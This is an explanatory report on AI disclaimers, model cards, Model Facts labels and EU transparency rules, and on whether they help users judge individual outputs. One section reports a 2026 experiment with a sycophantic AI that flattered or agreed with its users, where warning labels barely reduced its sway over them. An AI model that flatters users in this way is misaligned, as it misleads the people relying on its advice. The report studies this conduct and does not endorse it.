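The survey measured what people like to read, so it doesn't show that reading "Verify the results" would make them check more answers. Respondents also liked phrases such as "constantly improving", which don't help a user decide whether to accept an answer. The sentences about mistakes and verification appeared together in the same statement, so the request to verify came with a reason, and people might have liked it less on its own. The survey also showed each statement only once, so it didn't measure the effect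 of repetition. The advice against repetition is a reasonable inference from how many people already know that AI errs.

Respondents' accounts of their habits suggest that many losses come at the last step. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they check AI output at least sometimes, but only 13% said they always do. Some didn't check because they trusted the AI or used it only for unimportant things. Others said checking would take up the time they were using AI to save, a problem that rewording a warning does nothing to reduce.

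About 11% said they check when something looks suspicious. This would catch absurd answers but miss the plausible errors most likely to mislead people. Several respondents wanted to know how to check quickly, and one asked, "What categories are more reliable? What % of errors are found?" A one-line disclaimer can't easily fit the behavior descriptions and accuracy figure that this respondent requested.

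### Warnings and the style of the answer

Metzger and colleagues (2024) ran an online experiment with 594 participants, reported in *Empowering Calibrated (Dis-)Trust in Conversational Agents*. Telling people beforehand that a chatbot might give inaccurate information did not significantly affect their trust in it, but an authoritative writing style raised their trust. People who trusted the chatbot more also had more positive attitudes toward the subject it discussed.

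The warning appears to lose its effect when users decide what to believe, since people can accept that a chatbot makes mistakes in general and still find a confident answer convincing. A developer who wants users to doubt uncertain answers may therefore achieve more by changing how the chatbot writes them than by rewording the warning underneath. The experiment only partly supports this idea, because a less authoritative style could also lower trust in correct answers.

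### Detailed warnings about health advice

A longer warning with examples might work better than a single line if the line is too vague to be believed. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, compared the two in an experiment with 500 adults in the United States. All watched the same five chatbot conversations, about diabetes, depressive feelings, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating. For 116 of them, the only warning was the line "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of the chat window.

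The other 384 first read a series of cards, each of which named one risk of using AI, explained it briefly and showed a health conversation in which the chatbot replied inappropriately. In one conversation, a user mentions she and her partner are thinking about starting a family, and the chatbot assumes the partner is a husband. Some people saw general risks of language models, and others saw risks specific to health information. Half of the card conditions also included cards explaining how language models work and why the risks arise.

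This warning was hard to miss. Each card stayed on the screen for five seconds before readers were asked how important the information was and whether they had already known it. The researchers then measured trust with 11 questions, including whether AI is competent and whether people would act on its health advice.

| | Generic line only | Risk cards | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in AI for health information (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 2.73 | Lower with cards (p < 0.001) |
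| Confidence in deciding when to use AI (1 to 5) | 3.97 | 3.85 | No significant difference (p = 0.227) |

Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks (p = 0.021). Adding an explanation of how the models work made no significant difference (p = 0.071). People who read the cards were, on average, slightly less confident in deciding when to rely on AI, although Zhou and colleagues had predicted they would be more confident.

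Participants therefore believed the cards, at least for a few minutes. We don't know whether the cards improved anyone's decisions. Confidence is a poor measure of decision quality, and someone who has just learned about several unfamiliar risks may be right to feel less sure. The cards also differed from the generic line in length, timing and how much attention they required, so the experiment can't show that better wording alone lowered trust. People who have just read a series of bad chatbot answers may also guess what the researchers expect when asked about trust.

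Compared with the generic line, the cards made people less inclined to prefer AI over a traditional web search for medical questions (p = 0.006) and for help with managing a condition or impairment (p = 0.008). They made no significant difference for advice on a healthy lifestyle or for emotional companionship, where people preferred AI whether or not they had read the cards. People may have associated the risks with the uses where an error would be most harmful. But the experiment didn't measure which tool was better for each use, so it can't show that their preferences became more accurate.

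The same warning may also affect readers differently. Among people who knew more about AI, those who had read the cards were more confident in deciding when to rely on AI than those who had seen only the generic line. Among people who don't much enjoy analytical thinking, card readers were less confident than those who had seen the generic line. Both patterns need confirmation, because they come from a set of 15 exploratory tests and the researchers measured knowledge of AI with only two questions.

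### What chatbots now display

The fixed warnings in chatbot interfaces are still short and general. ChatGPT's 2023 warning, which Nahar and colleagues adapted, listed the kinds of content that might be wrong. The later warning, from the trial with medical students, dropped the list and added a request to check. This was an improvement by the standard of the highlighting exercise, but it is unknown whether it leads to more checking.

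Chatbots can also warn users within their answers, but medical disclaimers have become much rarer. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou sent 500 medical questions to language models from several companies. They counted a disclaimer only if the answer stated that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice. Such statements appeared in 26.3% of answers from the one model released in 2022, 12.4% from 2023 models, 7.5% from 2024 models and 0.97% from 2025 models.

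The researchers collected all the answers between February and April 2025, so the figures compare older and newer models rather than showing what users saw each year. Disclaimer rates also varied widely between companies. Among the 2024 models, Gemini 1.5 Flash included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5%.

Sharma and colleagues report that the share of answers about medical images that included a disclaimer fell from 19.6% for the 2023 models to 1.05% for the 2025 models. The 1.05% figure doesn't fit the rates they give for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash included a disclaimer for 27% of mammograms, 69% of chest X-rays and 26% of skin images. With those rates, the average across the four 2025 models is about 10%. Disclaimers did become less common, but probably not as rare as 1.05%.

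Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) did count it in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*. In July 2025, they sent 227 questions from real patients to four models, and 97% of the 908 answers advised consulting a medical professional. Grok 3, which was in both studies, never included a disclaimer as Sharma and colleagues defined it, but 89% of its answers in the later study told the patient to see a professional, sometimes urgently. The questions differed between the studies, but the difference in definition probably explains most of the gap.

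In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to classify 35,055 answers that 41 models gave to mental health questions. By the AI model's count, 85% of the answers recommended a professional, and 11% included a statement that the model answering was an AI, was not a doctor, or was not qualified to give medical advice. Human coders who checked a sample found advice to consult a professional in 74% of answers, compared with the AI model's 85%.

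The models' habits differed widely. Twenty-one of them included the "not a doctor" statement in fewer than 2% of their answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus included it in 91%. Flathers and colleagues saw no clear pattern across companies or generations, but their figures do show declines within several series of models. The table gives the share of answers with this statement when the question came from someone describing their own condition:

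| Company | Older model | Newer model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo: 12% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 31% | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 1% |
| xAI | Grok 4.3: 56% | Grok 4.6: 40% |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 Plus: 91% | Qwen 3.7 Plus: 51% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 2% | Claude Sonnet 5: 3% |

In all three studies, the researchers queried the models through the developer interface (API). Their figures therefore exclude any disclaimer that a chatbot's website or app shows under every answer, and the answers on the website or app may also differ.

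### Whether the decline matters

Sharma and colleagues consider the decline in disclaimers dangerous because people may mistake a fluent answer for one that a clinician has approved. They want disclaimers in every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the case. They also found that models that read medical images more accurately included fewer disclaimers (r = −0.64), and they warn that even an accurate model can't replace professional advice. The correlation doesn't show that accuracy caused the decline, since newer models may have become more accurate and included fewer disclaimers for separate reasons.

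None of the trials described so far tested whether the sentence "I am not a doctor" improves decisions. Most users presumably know that a chatbot isn't a doctor, so it adds little at the understanding step. Advice to see a doctor at least gives them something to do. Reis and colleagues cite an experiment by Bickmore and colleagues (2021) in which people who heard a disclaimer from a conversational assistant were more likely to contact a health professional. They also cite work suggesting that disclaimers alone change little.

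Advice to see a doctor can become as routine as the warning it replaces. In Reis and colleagues' study, a doctor and a psychologist judged that 77 of the 227 questions described symptoms for which online advice was enough at first. Three of the four models usually told these patients to see a professional anyway. A patient who reads that advice after every question learns nothing from it about her own case, and following it every time would lead to many unnecessary appointments.

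Urgent advice was more informative. All four models gave stronger advice when the symptoms were more serious. Only nine of the 87 answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 told the patient to seek help urgently were to low-urgency questions, as were two of GPT-4o's 23. Someone who has stopped noticing "see your doctor" could still learn something from "go to the emergency department now", because it doesn't appear in every answer.

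Models can also attach a warning to one part of an answer. In the audit by Flathers and colleagues, 541 answers about generalized anxiety mentioned a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative that can cause dependence. All but two included a warning about dependence, a time limit or a note that the drug shouldn't be the first choice. Such a warning helps the reader judge the treatment, but it doesn't indicate whether the AI's information about the treatment, such as the dose, is correct.

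### Disclaimers as legal protection

A disclaimer can be useful to a company even if it has no effect on users, because the company may hope to limit its liability by showing that it warned them. This would help explain why interface warnings are general enough to cover every possible error and are displayed constantly, so that every user has the chance to read them.

The legal motive is plausible but hard to establish from what chatbots display. Reis and colleagues read the frequent disclaimers and referrals in medical answers as a sign that developers know about liability risks. But several companies' newer models seldom include the "not a doctor" statement, which would be an obvious form of legal protection. The companies may be relying on the standing warning and their terms of use instead, or the statement may have disappeared as a side effect of training. Sharma and colleagues say they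 can't determine the cause because developers don't publish how these safety features work.

The protection also has limits. Blanchard and colleagues discuss *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 decision by a tribunal in British Columbia, Canada. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after traveling. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for the misleading information, even though the correct policy was available elsewhere on its website.

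The airline relied on that correct page, not on a warning next to the chatbot's answer, so the decision doesn't settle whether a prominent disclaimer would have protected the airline. It does suggest that a company can't count on customers to check one part of its website against another. "Check important info" is therefore a doubtful defense for a company whose chatbot answers questions about its own prices and rules, because customers may reasonably think that asking the company is how to check.

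For professionals who use a chatbot in their own work, a warning to check the output describes a duty they already have. According to Blanchard and colleagues, courts that penalized lawyers for citing invented cases treated the errors as a failure to verify, not as an excusable fault in the tool. Reis and colleagues write that doctors remain legally responsible for their patients' care whether they relied on AI or on a traditional source.

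## Model cards and why they often fail end users

A model card can describe a model's failures in more detail than a one-line warning. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the format because companies were releasing models with very little information about their weaknesses. People often discovered errors only once a system was in use. For example, the graduate student Joy Buolamwini found that commercial face-recognition systems couldn't detect her face.

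Model cards can be useful to developers, buyers and auditors, but there is much less evidence that they help people decide whether to accept a particular output.

### What a card contains and who it is for

Mitchell and colleagues designed the model card to be one or two pages long, with nine sections that cover the model's origin and version, its intended uses, factors that may affect its performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, test results, ethical considerations, and remaining caveats.

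The proposal's main requirement is that developers break down test results by group, and by combinations such as age and gender, because an overall figure can hide poor performance on some people. The relevant factors also include cameras and lighting. A complete card would therefore contain information that could be used to write behavior descriptions. Its section on intended uses could also state a condition that users can check, such as that a model isn't suitable for very short texts.

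Mitchell and colleagues list seven groups of readers: AI practitioners, model developers, software developers, policymakers, organizations that may adopt a model, people with some knowledge of machine learning, and people affected by a model. The list doesn't mention someone deciding whether to accept a particular output. Affected people come closest, but the card is meant to help them understand the model or seek a remedy. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) reports a concern that such documents suit practitioners and regulators better than the people a model affects. Mitchell and colleagues left it to future work to study how different readers interpret and use the information.

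### Following one limitation to one photograph

One of the two sample cards in the original proposal describes a model that detects smiles in photographs. The card's charts show that the false discovery rate (the share of photographs labeled "smiling" in which the person isn't smiling) is much higher for older men than for other groups.

Suppose a care home employee uses this model to find cheerful photographs of residents for a newsletter. The model labels a photograph of an 80-year-old man as smiling, and she looks up its model card.

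| What she needs to know | What the card offers |
| --- | --- |
| Does the result apply to my photographs? | Tests on photographs of celebrities |
| How likely is this label to be wrong? | Four error rates with similar names |
| Is this one of the difficult cases? | A group of "old" men, with no age given |
| What should I do? | Suggestions for better test data |

The developers tested the model on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs whose subjects annotators had labeled young or old by appearance. A celebrity labeled old may be decades younger than care home residents. According to the card, the collection also lacks information about skin type, cameras and lighting. The error rate for snapshots taken in a care home could be quite different.

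The employee needs the false discovery rate, which is the share of "smiling" labels that are wrong, because she is looking at a photograph that already has that label. She could easily confuse it with the false positive rate, which is the share of unsmiling people whom the model labels as smiling. The false discovery rate also depends on how many people smile, so if smiles are rarer among the residents than among the celebrities, a larger share of the "smiling" labels will probably be wrong.

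She can see that the resident is an older man, so this condition is easier to recognize than many. But the card also shows that the model misses many smiles among men in general. If she remembers only that it is "bad with men", she will no longer know which label to doubt or why.

The card's caveats concern missing annotations and the ideal test set, which matter to a developer. In the paper's main text, Mitchell and colleagues suggest further training on photographs of older men, which the employee can't do. Her best response is to look at the photograph rather than reject the label for every older man, because the error rates on the card range from 4% to 14% and the label is usually right. A sentence written for her might read, "This program sometimes labels older men as smiling when they aren't, so look at these photographs before you use them."

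That sentence gives her a condition and an action but no error rate. To give her a trustworthy rate, the developers would have to test the model on photographs like hers.

The second sample card describes a model that scores online comments for toxicity. Its first version performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", which any moderator can spot. The card reports this with "pinned AUC", which measures how well the scores separate toxic comments from harmless ones, but not whether harmless comments score too high or toxic ones too low. A moderator therefore can't tell which way to correct the score. The card also shows that a later version performed much more evenly across the groups, so a moderator who still doubted the model because of the first version's weakness would be relying on outdated information.

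### What developers leave out

The inventors of the format wrote both sample cards, and most developers provide much less. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analyzed the cards on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In October 2022, it hosted 74,970 models, of which 32,111 (43%) had a card. Those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to find out which sections each card contained:

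| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Counting the models without cards, only about 7% of all models came with a limitations section.

A limitations section may also contain little that a user could act on. About 30% of these sections discussed limits of the data and 27% discussed limits of the model. Many sentences made only general statements, for example that the training data might contain all sorts of biases. Others came closer to describing when a model fails, such as a warning that a summary may leave out information from the end of a long text. Among the most downloaded models, 89% of the limitations sections included a disclaimer, for instance that a model is not a clinical diagnostic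 tool.

The evaluation sections tended to give results for a whole test set, without the breakdown by group that Mitchell and colleagues had asked for. Someone writing a behavior description from such a card would not find the necessary figures.

Liang and colleagues cite an internal Hugging Face study which found that the sections on limitations and uses were the hardest to write. They also note that model cards, unlike scientific papers, have no peer review to catch a one-sided account. Software can fill in some sections automatically, and about 85% of the environmental-impact sections appeared to come from model-building tools. Describing where a model fails is much harder to automate, because someone first has to decide which kinds of cases to test.

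Later audits found similar gaps, although their figures vary widely:

- *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) inspected 500 cards by hand. Of these, 96% lacked information on bias, risks and limitations, and 99% did not describe uses for which the model was unsuitable.
- *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards. More than 90% described the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. Many mentioned limitations, but few described them in depth.
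- *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) used software to extract information about some 98,000 models. It found technical limitations for 16.7% of them.
- *Learning From the Best* (2026) looked at 18 cards for popular models and found text on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12.

These figures don't show whether cards have improved since 2022, because the audits covered different models and counted different things. A keyword search counts any mention of limitations, while a human reader may expect an actual explanation. More widely used models also tend to have fuller cards, but even a full card can fail its readers in the three ways described below.

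### Failure to reach the user

Someone who uses an app built on a Hugging Face model would have to find out which model the app uses, look up its card and read it before relying on an output. The developer who chose the model may have read the card, but the user has no particular reason to know it exists.

The large AI companies publish documents about their well-known products. Many are system cards, which describe a whole product or service, including its safeguards. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) lists OpenAI's system cards for models such as GPT-5, and 22 system cards from Meta on the AI behind Facebook and Instagram. Microsoft publishes similar "Transparency Notes" for its Copilot products, and Google publishes model cards for Gemini and Gemma.

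Publishing a document doesn't ensure that end users read it, and neither *Blueprints of Trust* nor the audits of Hugging Face measured how many do. A card for a general chatbot also has to cover many more uses than a card for a smile detector, so a user with a question about her taxes would have to search for the part that applies to her.

An expert interviewed for *Interactive Model Cards* (Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues, 2022) observed that some people read documentation only when they run into a problem. A person who receives a plausible wrong answer doesn't know there is a problem, so she has no reason to read it.

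Cards may be better at reaching people who are choosing a model, because those people visit the page where the card appears. Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and compared their downloads with those of 92 similar models. In one batch of 16 models, average weekly downloads rose by 29% after the cards went up, significantly more than in the comparison group. In the other 26, the change was about 2%, the same as in the comparison group. The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch.

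The mixed result leaves it uncertain whether the cards increased downloads. Even an increase would not show that people made better choices, because an honest account of a model's limitations should sometimes lead a reader to download a different one.

### Failure to be understood

Crisan and colleagues interviewed ten experts in fields such as machine learning and AI ethics, and then 20 analysts who used machine learning at work but had no university training in it, in statistics or in computer science. All ten experts doubted that such people would understand a standard model card or know how to act on it.

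The analysts had even more trouble than the researchers expected. Each looked at a real card for a sentiment analysis model, which labels text as positive or negative. Almost half could not correctly explain what the model did. Four thought it was a general text classifier, and one mistook the dataset's name for the model's. Three others answered correctly but weren't sure. The confusion arose partly because the model was adapted from another, and the relevant information was spread over two cards.

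Someone who doesn't know what a model does can't interpret its performance figures. Familiar words also confused readers. One analyst thought "bias" was a technical term for how a model fits its data and didn't connect it with discrimination. Another wondered how she was supposed to know which uses were unintended.

The researchers had also built an interactive card with a plain summary, definitions, and warnings about results based on few examples. Analysts could type in their own sentences, see how the model labeled them, and disagree with the labels. Of the 20 analysts, 18 found this card easier to read and understand, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work.

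This comparison favored the interactive card because everyone saw the standard card first. By the time they received a demonstration of the interactive card, they had already spent time trying to work out what the model did. Crisan and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to layout, wording and warnings, which developers could add to an ordinary card. Even a clear card must be quick to read, since one analyst expected to lose patience after 30 to 40 seconds.

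The study collected opinions and explanations, so it can't show whether either card improved decisions. The analysts were also thinking mainly about which model to use, and a person can understand a card well enough to choose a model and still not know when to override the model's output.

### Failure to bear on the decision

Doctors may want the kind of information a model card contains but be unable to use it. In *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists, doctors who examine tissue for disease, before, during and after showing them an AI's predictions about prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know the AI's strengths and limitations, its medical point of view and what its developers had designed it to do well. They compared this to what they know about colleagues they ask for a second opinion.

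The researchers later wrote training materials for a prostate cancer assistant. *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) reports that the pathologists didn't know what to do with common performance figures, such as precision (the share of the AI's positive findings that are right) and recall (the share of real cases that it finds). One reason was that they didn't know their own accuracy on the same kinds of case.

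The development team compared the model with general pathologists and found that it was especially helpful in telling grade group 1, the least severe grade of cancer, from grade group 2. Based on this finding, the materials advised pathologists who were unsure between the two grades to carefully consider the AI's answer if it was group 1, because pathologists tended to grade such cases too severely.

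This advice starts from the pathologist's own doubt, so she can recognize when it applies. She also learns which of the AI's answers deserves attention and what mistake she might otherwise make.

Rewriting a model card in plainer language would not have given pathologists some of the other facts they wanted, because those facts did not exist yet. They asked how the model performed on difficult material such as crushed tissue, but the team couldn't calculate this because it had not labeled those cases in its data.

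Twenty pathologists read the materials and then used the assistant in an eight-week study, with a short written reminder each week. Eight of the 17 who gave feedback at the end did not mention the advice about the two grades, even though many participants called it the most useful part of the materials.

| Grading accuracy | Mentioned the advice | Did not mention it | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
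| With the AI | 78% | 72% | 0.003 |
| Without the AI | 71% | 69% | 0.48 |

The first group gained 7 points from the AI and the second gained 3, which fits the idea that remembering the advice helped. The two groups were similarly accurate without the AI, which suggests that the first was not simply more skilled. But Cai and colleagues made the comparison after the fact and caution that it doesn't establish a cause. Pathologists who paid more attention to the AI may have both remembered the advice and used the AI better. The study also had no group without the materials.

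Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, came closer to testing whether facts from a model card change decisions. They asked 32 physicians to choose between two treatments, called red and blue, for 12 invented patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The physicians chose three times for each patient:

- They first saw the results of a clinical trial, which favored red.
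- They then saw an AI's predictions for the individual patient.
- Finally, they read whether the AI's training data had included similar patients, and how well the AI had performed in external tests.

For one patient, the AI predicted no survival benefit from the red treatment, and 23 of the 32 physicians switched to the blue treatment. They then read that the AI's training data had included no similar patients. Only three physicians changed their choice again, although average confidence fell. For another patient unlike those in the training data, the AI again predicted no survival benefit from red, but it also predicted more side effects from blue. Nine physicians changed their choice after reading about the training data. They may have been more willing to change because the AI's prediction gave them less reason to prefer blue.

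The physicians who kept their choice may not have been wrong, since the experiment had no correct answers. Both patients were also too ill to have qualified for the trial. The information about training data made the AI's prediction less convincing without making the trial any more relevant, so it gave the physicians no better basis for a decision. In an interview, one of them said there was no good answer.

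The good test results may also have made the warning less effective. Another physician treated the statement about training data as just a disclaimer because the AI had performed well, and the statement's honesty even made the physician more confident.

For three of the patients, a fourth step reported whether the AI had reproduced the trial's findings in other data. Confidence rose when it had and fell when it had not, though the changes were statistically significant for only one patient. Of the 32 physicians, 20 could not correctly explain what this check involved. People therefore don't need to understand a fact about a model to respond to it, and understanding a fact doesn't always make it useful to them.

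This experiment is only indirect evidence about model cards. The physicians saw the AI's predictions before they saw the facts about the AI's quality, and some may have been reluctant to reverse a choice they had just made. A card read beforehand might have influenced them more, or they might have forgotten it by the time it mattered. Hussain and colleagues also had no group that made the third choice without the extra information. A direct test would give a full model card to a random half of users and then score everyone's decisions. Hussain and colleagues did not run such a test, and neither did Crisan and colleagues or Cai and colleagues.

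### What cards do well

These failures do less damage if someone other than the end user reads the card and acts on it. A hospital choosing an AI product makes one decision that affects thousands of later cases, so it can justify having a specialist study the documentation. *Blueprints of Trust* describes the account of known weaknesses as perhaps the most useful part of a system card, because an organization can add safeguards in response. The care home could have a person review every photograph of an older man that the model labels as smiling. This would protect the employee from the error even if they had never heard of a false discovery rate. Organizations can also use this information for impact assessments, including those required by law.

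Similarly, nearly all the analysts Crisan et al. interviewed described, without being asked, how the interactive card would help them share information with colleagues or clients. One said it would be a "godsend" for getting a machine-learning tool approved.

A short document can help people without technical training judge a proposed AI system. In an experiment reported in *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), 235 developers, compliance experts and members of the public wrote an email for or against such a system. Some used a full impact assessment report, and others used a card that presented this kind of information more clearly. Those with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. Participants judged the system as a whole, so the experiment didn't test whether the card would help them spot a wrong output.

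Cards also create a record for auditors, and for people harmed by a model who want to know whether its developer knew about the problem. The reliability of that record depends on the developer's honesty. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a standard format can't prevent misleading results, and recommend combining cards with other measures, such as outside audits.

Finally, cards can supply the facts for texts that users do see. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a system that presents the same evaluation records as a summary for non-technical readers and in detail for specialists. This avoids writing two separate documents that may become inconsistent. However, a summary of test results cannot, on its own, guide someone looking at a single output.

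It isn't obvious who should take that step. In its study of model-card readers, Hugging Face notes that having product managers write the page separates the model's creators from its audience, while engineers may stress only certain kinds of information. Cai and colleagues had engineers, designers, project managers and doctors work on the materials together, and found that the choice of question made a large difference. When they asked an engineer to describe a model's inputs, the engineer answered "images and metadata". They then asked what information a doctor would normally consider that the model did not receive, and the engineer named the progression of the disease over time. That answer gives a doctor who knows the patient's history a concrete reason to question the model's output.

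## Labels and instructions written for users

Cai and colleagues' advice to pathologists started from the doctor's decision instead of the model's test results. Other teams have written for similar users in a standard format, and some governments have required developers to do so. Unlike chatbot disclaimers, these labels and instructions often name conditions in which people shouldn't rely on a system. It is less clear that they improve decisions, because the label experiments described below mostly measured trust and other attitudes.

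### The Model Facts label

Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*, proposed a one-page "Model Facts" label for clinicians who use machine learning models to help make decisions. The idea came from their work at Duke University on a model that predicts, at admission, a patient's risk of dying during the hospital stay. The model performed well, and the team planned to use it to start early conversations about the goals of care, but then someone asked whether it could also help decide which patients should go to intensive care.

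Even accurate predictions can harm patients if they are used for the wrong decisions. Sendak and colleagues discuss a model, described by Microsoft researchers in 2015, that predicted deaths among pneumonia patients. It rated patients with asthma as lower-risk because hospitals had sent them to intensive care. A hospital that gave these patients less care because of their low predicted risk would withdraw the treatment that had kept the risk low. Doctors can't learn about this danger from an accuracy figure, so they also need to know which decisions the model is meant for.

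The team first wrote a fact sheet for the mortality model. According to *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model*, the sheet warns against using the model to prioritize patients for intensive care or to limit their treatment. The Model Facts label has a similar purpose, and the published sample covers a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It has seven parts:

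| Part of the label | What a clinician could use it for |
| --- | --- |
| Model name, locale and version | Checking that the label belongs to the model and hospital she is working with |
| Summary | Learning what the model predicts |
| How the model calculates the risk score | Noticing facts about a patient that the model ignores |
| Validation and performance | Judging how well the model works on local patients |
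| Uses and directions | Seeing which patients and decisions the model is for |
| Warnings | Knowing when not to use the model |
| Other information | Finding the publications behind the label |

The sample warns clinicians not to use the model in settings where it hasn't been evaluated, after a patient's first episode of sepsis, or in an intensive care unit without further evaluation. It also warns against assigning treatment automatically.

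A clinician can usually tell whether these warnings apply, since she knows where the patient is and can look up earlier episodes. But not every warning describes a known failure. The one about intensive care means only that someone should evaluate the model there before using it. Software could also enforce that warning by hiding the score for intensive-care patients. The written label matters more for misuse that software can't detect, such as a doctor glancing at a mortality score while deciding who gets the last intensive-care bed.

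Sendak and colleagues criticize the AUC, a common performance measure, for not helping clinicians decide what to do after an alert. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. The chance that a flagged patient has the condition depends on how common the condition is, which the AUC doesn't take into account.

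The sample label includes the AUC and the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are right. As with the insurance-fraud tool, that share will be smaller in a hospital where the condition is rare, even if the AUC is the same as elsewhere. Sendak and colleagues want each hospital that adopts a model to have its own label, with a record of changes that all users can see.

The designers of the Model Facts label proposed it without testing its effect, and wrote that it needed rigorous evaluation before anyone adopted it. They pointed to "Drug Facts" boxes for medicines, which researchers had evaluated in several randomized trials. *Accelerating health system innovation* reports that Duke's innovation institute creates Model Facts sheets for its machine learning projects. This shows that a hospital can produce them routinely, but not that they improve clinicians' decisions.

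Interviews in *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* suggest how to get clinicians to read such a label. Participants wanted the information inside the software and available at all times, with practice sessions to help clinicians remember it. They also preferred statistical terms such as "false positives" to developers' jargon. Familiar terms may not be enough, though, since the pathologists in Cai and colleagues' study didn't know what to do with figures for precision and recall.

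### Certificates and warning labels

A certificate gives users someone else's judgment of a system rather than facts about when the system fails. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) uses signaling theory to explain the appeal of certificates. Developers know more about their system than users do, and a certificate can convey some of that knowledge and show that the developer is willing to be open.

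Studies of whether labels raise trust have had mixed results. Kim and colleagues (2016) found that seals on shopping websites raised trust and eased customers' concerns. A 2008 study found that labels had no effect, perhaps because participants didn't know what the label meant, and a 2024 study found no effect of AI certificates. Some of the disagreement might be explained by a 2020 theory that labels raise trust only up to a tipping point, so a label on a system that already seems trustworthy doesn't raise trust further.

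A certificate is also a global statement, so even one that raises trust can't help a user find the answers that are wrong.

The word on a label can also affect what people believe about a system. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, had 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. Participants then judged three scenarios and answered questions about accepting the technology. Those who had read about "trustworthy" AI expected it to be easier to use and saw it as more benevolent, but their judgments of the scenarios did not differ significantly from the other group's. Perceived benevolence is no guide to how often the car's software errs. Participants had no AI advice to follow or override, so the experiment doesn't show whether these beliefs affect reliance.

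A larger experiment measured both attitudes and the influence of an AI's advice. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports on 2,610 people and an AI that was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to flatter or agree with its users. Some people saw no label. The others saw one of three increasingly severe labels: a basic disclosure that this was an AI, a disclosure of its sycophancy, or a disclosure of its impact. The basic disclosure made no detectable difference. The table shows the effects of the other two, compared with no label, as Cohen's d:

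| What people rated | Sycophancy label | Impact label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moral trust in the AI | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Its objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling understood and cared for | No significant change | No significant change |

All eight drops were statistically significant but small. Only three reached 0.15, which the researchers had specified in advance as the smallest effect of interest.

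The labels had a limited effect on how much the AI's advice swayed people. People may have kept listening because the AI still seemed to understand them, although the experiment can't establish this. The sycophancy label was also hard for readers to apply. It names a specific fault, unlike "AI can make mistakes", but someone reading a favorable reply can't easily tell whether the AI is flattering her or she is right.

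### What the EU will require

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes certain AI used in hiring, credit and medical devices. In the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 13*, providers (the companies that supply these systems) must include instructions with "concise, complete, correct and clear information". Several of the required items correspond to kinds of statement that researchers have tested:

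| The instructions must state | Closest kind of statement |
| --- | --- |
| The level of accuracy to expect, and how it was measured | Accuracy figure |
| Known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy | Failure condition |
| Known or foreseeable circumstances that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | Warning about use |
| When appropriate, performance for particular people or groups | Behavior description |

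The third item covers misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee, so it could include a case like the mortality model and the intensive-care bed. The instructions must also describe human oversight measures and any changes to the system that the provider planned in advance. Where applicable, they must include information that helps deployers interpret the output and use it appropriately.

This is far more than a generic disclaimer contains. Providers must name circumstances that may affect accuracy, but the article doesn't explicitly require a separate accuracy figure for each one. If a program that ranks job applications does badly on photographed résumés, its provider might write "Accuracy may vary with document quality," which names a circumstance, or "The program misreads about one photographed résumé in three, so open the original before rejecting the applicant," which adds a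 rate and an action. The requirement for clear and complete information may push providers toward the second version, depending on how regulators interpret it.

The instructions are also addressed to "deployers". Springlex's *Article 13 Transparency and provision of information to deployers* defines a deployer as a person, company, public authority or other body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A doctor with her own practice may be both the deployer and the person who reads the output. When a large company uses a system to rank job applicants, the company is the deployer, but a recruiter reads the rankings. The provider can meet its duty under Article 13 by giving the company good instructions, even if the recruiter never sees them.

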